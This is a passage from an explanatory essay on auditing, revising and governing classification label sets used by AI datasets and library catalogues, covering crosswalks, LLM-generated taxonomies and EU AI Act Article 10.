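The overall figure of 6% makes the change look minor, although it affected nearly half of the letters from disabled residents. Some language models give different answers when asked the same question again, so the auditor should also run the old list twice. If five letters change label between those two runs, a few of the 60 changes are probably noise. It is also useful to try the labels in a different order.

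The count shows who moved to a different category but not whether the new labels are better. To judge that, people have to read a sample of the letters without knowing which list produced each label.

The auditor should report the result for the most affected group as well as the average. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes how the auditing firm Eticas grades a system by its worst result. In its example, an early version of GPT-4 disclosed private email addresses in 0% of trials under the easiest test, 51% under a harder one and 84% under the hardest. An average would not show how quickly the system's protection failed as the tests got harder.

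### Following old versions

An audit that covers only the current list of categories is incomplete if people still use models with the old list. The auditor can search the main model-sharing sites for the dataset's name, the number of categories and a few distinctive labels, then ask the maintainers of any matching models to add a notice. Outsiders can't get a copy of the model behind an online service, so the auditor needs to save the service's answers to a fixed set of inputs at regular intervals.

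Permanent identifiers make it easier to trace changes to categories. Eticas ties each audit to a numbered version of its list of risks. When it widened the category "pii-leakage" and renamed it "sensitive-information-leakage", it redirected the old identifier to the new entry. ImageNet's maintainers could similarly link the number of each deleted category to a record of when and why it was removed, though this would help only people who look up the number.

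Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe a product of their own firm, Eticas, which keeps most of its grading thresholds private. Outsiders can see which risks Eticas tests for, but without those thresholds they can't check most of its grades.

### Editing, overriding or adding a vocabulary

If one body maintains a scheme that many people use, it can correct a label once for everyone, as the Library of Congress did when it changed "Gays" to "Gay people". Central control is also the arrangement most exposed to pressure, as "Lake America" showed, because whoever controls the list can impose a bad label as easily as remove one. Central edits have less effect with AI datasets because they don't change existing copies or trained models.

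A local override lets users of a classification scheme change a label without waiting for its editors. Libraries replaced the heading "Illegal aliens" years before the national list changed. A developer needs only a few minutes to change the name a classifier displays, which is enough when the new name fits the same cases. Whoever makes an override has to preserve it through the next update, and people who share data need to know about it.

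Parallel vocabularies let several names or schemes coexist, as Canada's separate list of headings does for "Lake Ontario". But in a closed label set, two names for the same thing compete. An image classifier given both "illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant" would have to choose between them for each face, and might do so by skin colour or clothing. It is safer to store both as names for one category and choose the wording at display time. An image classifier should not have a category for these two terms at all, though, because a face doesn't show legal status.

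### Removing person labels or opening the vocabulary

Removing labels for social groups prevents a model from applying them wrongly, but it can also make those groups invisible. Katzman and colleagues see this as a conflict between two of the harms they identify. Deleting the labels is the obvious remedy for reifying social groups, but to avoid erasing those groups, the obvious step is to make sure the labels exist and work.

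They suggest deciding whether to remove labels based on how the system will be used. A social media company might remove labels that could stereotype or demean people, while a company that describes pictures for blind users might decide that leaving people out is worse. A library can rarely remove headings such as "Women accountants", because readers need them to find books, and catalogers don't have to guess anything about a stranger to apply them.

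Removing offensive material has a similar risk, because someone first has to identify it. When the website Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities.

An open vocabulary lets a model describe something in any words, so it never has to choose between "thief" and "nurse" for a photograph of a child. Similarly, replacing approved library headings with free keywords would have spared cataloguers from using "Illegal aliens", but readers would have had to try every possible phrase to find all the books on the subject. Value judgments would remain in the words each cataloguer or model tended to use, and critics would have no list to read. An auditor would have to collect thousands of answers and group them, which again requires categories.

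An open vocabulary is probably best for describing single items to one person, and a fixed list of labels for counting and searching. A system can use both, as long as the fixed list includes "none of these".

### Taxonomies written by language models

Developers can now have a language model write the categories. *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that sorts customer feedback without a person supplying a starting list of categories. One model extracts useful passages, and the system groups similar ones. Another model then turns the groups into specific topics with definitions and builds broader categories above them.

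The system scores the result on three measures and revises it until all three are high enough. Exclusivity measures how different the most specific topics are from one another:

$$E = 100\,\left(1 - \text{average cosine similarity between pairs of topics}\right)$$

Exhaustivity is the percentage of extracted passages that match at least one topic in meaning (a cosine similarity of 0.65 or more). Granularity measures how specific and usable the topics are. The system beat the best earlier method by an average of 11.8, 20.5 and 15.7 points on the three measures. It had an advantage because it revises its output to raise these same scores, but human judges also preferred its taxonomies.

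Exclusivity and exhaustivity look only at the most specific topics, so they can't detect a value judgment in where a category is placed. If someone moved a topic about same-sex couples from "family" to "deviant behaviour", neither score would change. Mukku and colleagues also use a language model to check whether each path down the tree makes sense, which might catch the mistake if the model recognises it. Exclusivity could also discourage useful distinctions, because separate topics for two neighbouring peoples would probably have similar meanings and lower the score.

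Building categories from a collection of texts is an automated form of literary warrant, the practice of basing categories on existing documents, and both miss whatever the documents leave out. The topics reflect what people wrote in the feedback, so they will miss customers who could not use the complaint form. Exhaustivity won't reveal this gap, because it counts only passages that the first model extracted.

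Models can also add assumptions that users didn't ask for. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree and got a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. The pictures had the same basic form when they said they were from Iran or asked in Persian. A botanist might think of a tree as part of a network of roots and fungi. The researchers also questioned four chatbots, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and found that other ways of thinking about the world rarely appeared in the answers, even when they were in the training data.

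Haghighi and colleagues call their exercises a kind of thought experiment. They used models that are now old and did not ask them to write taxonomies, so their results don't measure how often model-written taxonomies leave out categories. But the results do suggest checking for such omissions. For example, a model asked to list kinds of therapy might include many for individuals and none in which a community heals together. A second model may not reveal the omission if it learned from similar text. A better test is to ask people from several communities to write their own lists before they see the model's.

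Model-written taxonomies would have helped little in the library disputes. A model could have suggested ten replacements for "Illegal aliens" in a few seconds, but the librarians already had several. The difficulty was deciding who could choose among them.

### Who proposes, who decides and who can appeal

Anyone who uses a system or is described by its labels should be able to propose a change. The proposal should name the label, the judgment it carries and the harm it does, but it need not include a perfect replacement. Maintainers should decide separately whether the old label is acceptable and what should replace it, so that a flaw in a suggested term such as "Undocumented immigrants" is not a reason to keep the old one.

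The people who decide whether to change a label should be named, and they should have to meet a deadline and publish their reasons. They should also state a general test for every label, as Robert Spitzer did for mental disorders. Otherwise the outcome of each dispute depends on which group has more sympathy or power. They should weigh public comments by the evidence in them, not by how many there are.

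Appeals should be open to outsiders, unlike the psychiatrists' vote of 1974, and should go to people who did not make the first decision. In an AI company, that probably means someone outside the product team, which has a reason to avoid the cost of relabelling.

A minimum comment period protects against hasty changes but is too slow when a program is labeling people with slurs. Maintainers should be able to suspend a label at once and invite comments before they decide on a permanent change. This exception should cover only suspensions, so it would not have allowed the Library to adopt "Lake America" without comments, since that decision added a new name and the old one was harming nobody.

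Small projects can't run a procedure like this for every label, but they can still publish their list of labels, provide an address for complaints, and respond to those complaints publicly.

### Recording the change

Each new version of a list needs a number, a date, the reasons for its changes and a crosswalk from the previous version. The crosswalk should say how closely each pair of labels matches, because that determines whether a program can update the old data:

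| Old label | New label | Relation | Can a program convert old records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gays | Gay people | Same meaning | Yes |
| Moors (The race) | Muslims | New label is broader | Yes, but not back again |
| Juvenile delinquents | Juvenile prisoners (proposed) | New label is narrower | No |
| Police officer, policeman | Separate labels | One label becomes two | No |

Eticas similarly grades each link in its crosswalks as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. Its entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups has ten links to categories in other organisations' frameworks, and none is an exact match. Listing the pairs without grades would have made the categories look interchangeable. The old labels should stay in the record after the model stops using them, so that historians and later auditors can find them.

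### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require some companies to do part of this work. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data that developers use to train and test high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The article requires data practices suited to the system's purpose. These practices must address the data's origin, labelling, possible biases, gaps that prevent compliance with the Act, and assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

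This requirement about assumptions comes closest to an audit of categories. If a company wanted to label applicants "reliable" from video interviews, it would have to state the assumption that a video can show reliability. Article 10 also requires developers to consider where people will use the system, which is a reason not to rely on an American list of social groups in Bulgaria.

But the article doesn't mention label taxonomies. It requires data that are as free of errors as possible, but a picture can be labeled correctly under a bad definition. It also doesn't give the people whom the labels describe a right to propose changes or receive reasons. Many of the systems in the disputes over ImageNet, such as a program that tags holiday photographs, probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

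No company has to comply with Article 10 yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the compliance dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding rules, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management, so it is still unclear how much a company will have to record about where its labels came from.

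To check whether a new list of labels affects disabled people more than others, an auditor has to know who is disabled, and European law restricts the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the rules, adds Article 4a, which allows this use in exceptional cases if the check is strictly necessary and other data, such as anonymised or synthetic records, would not work. The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. To allow later comparisons, an auditor should therefore save the totals for each group, such as 45 changed labels out of 100, before the company deletes the individual records.
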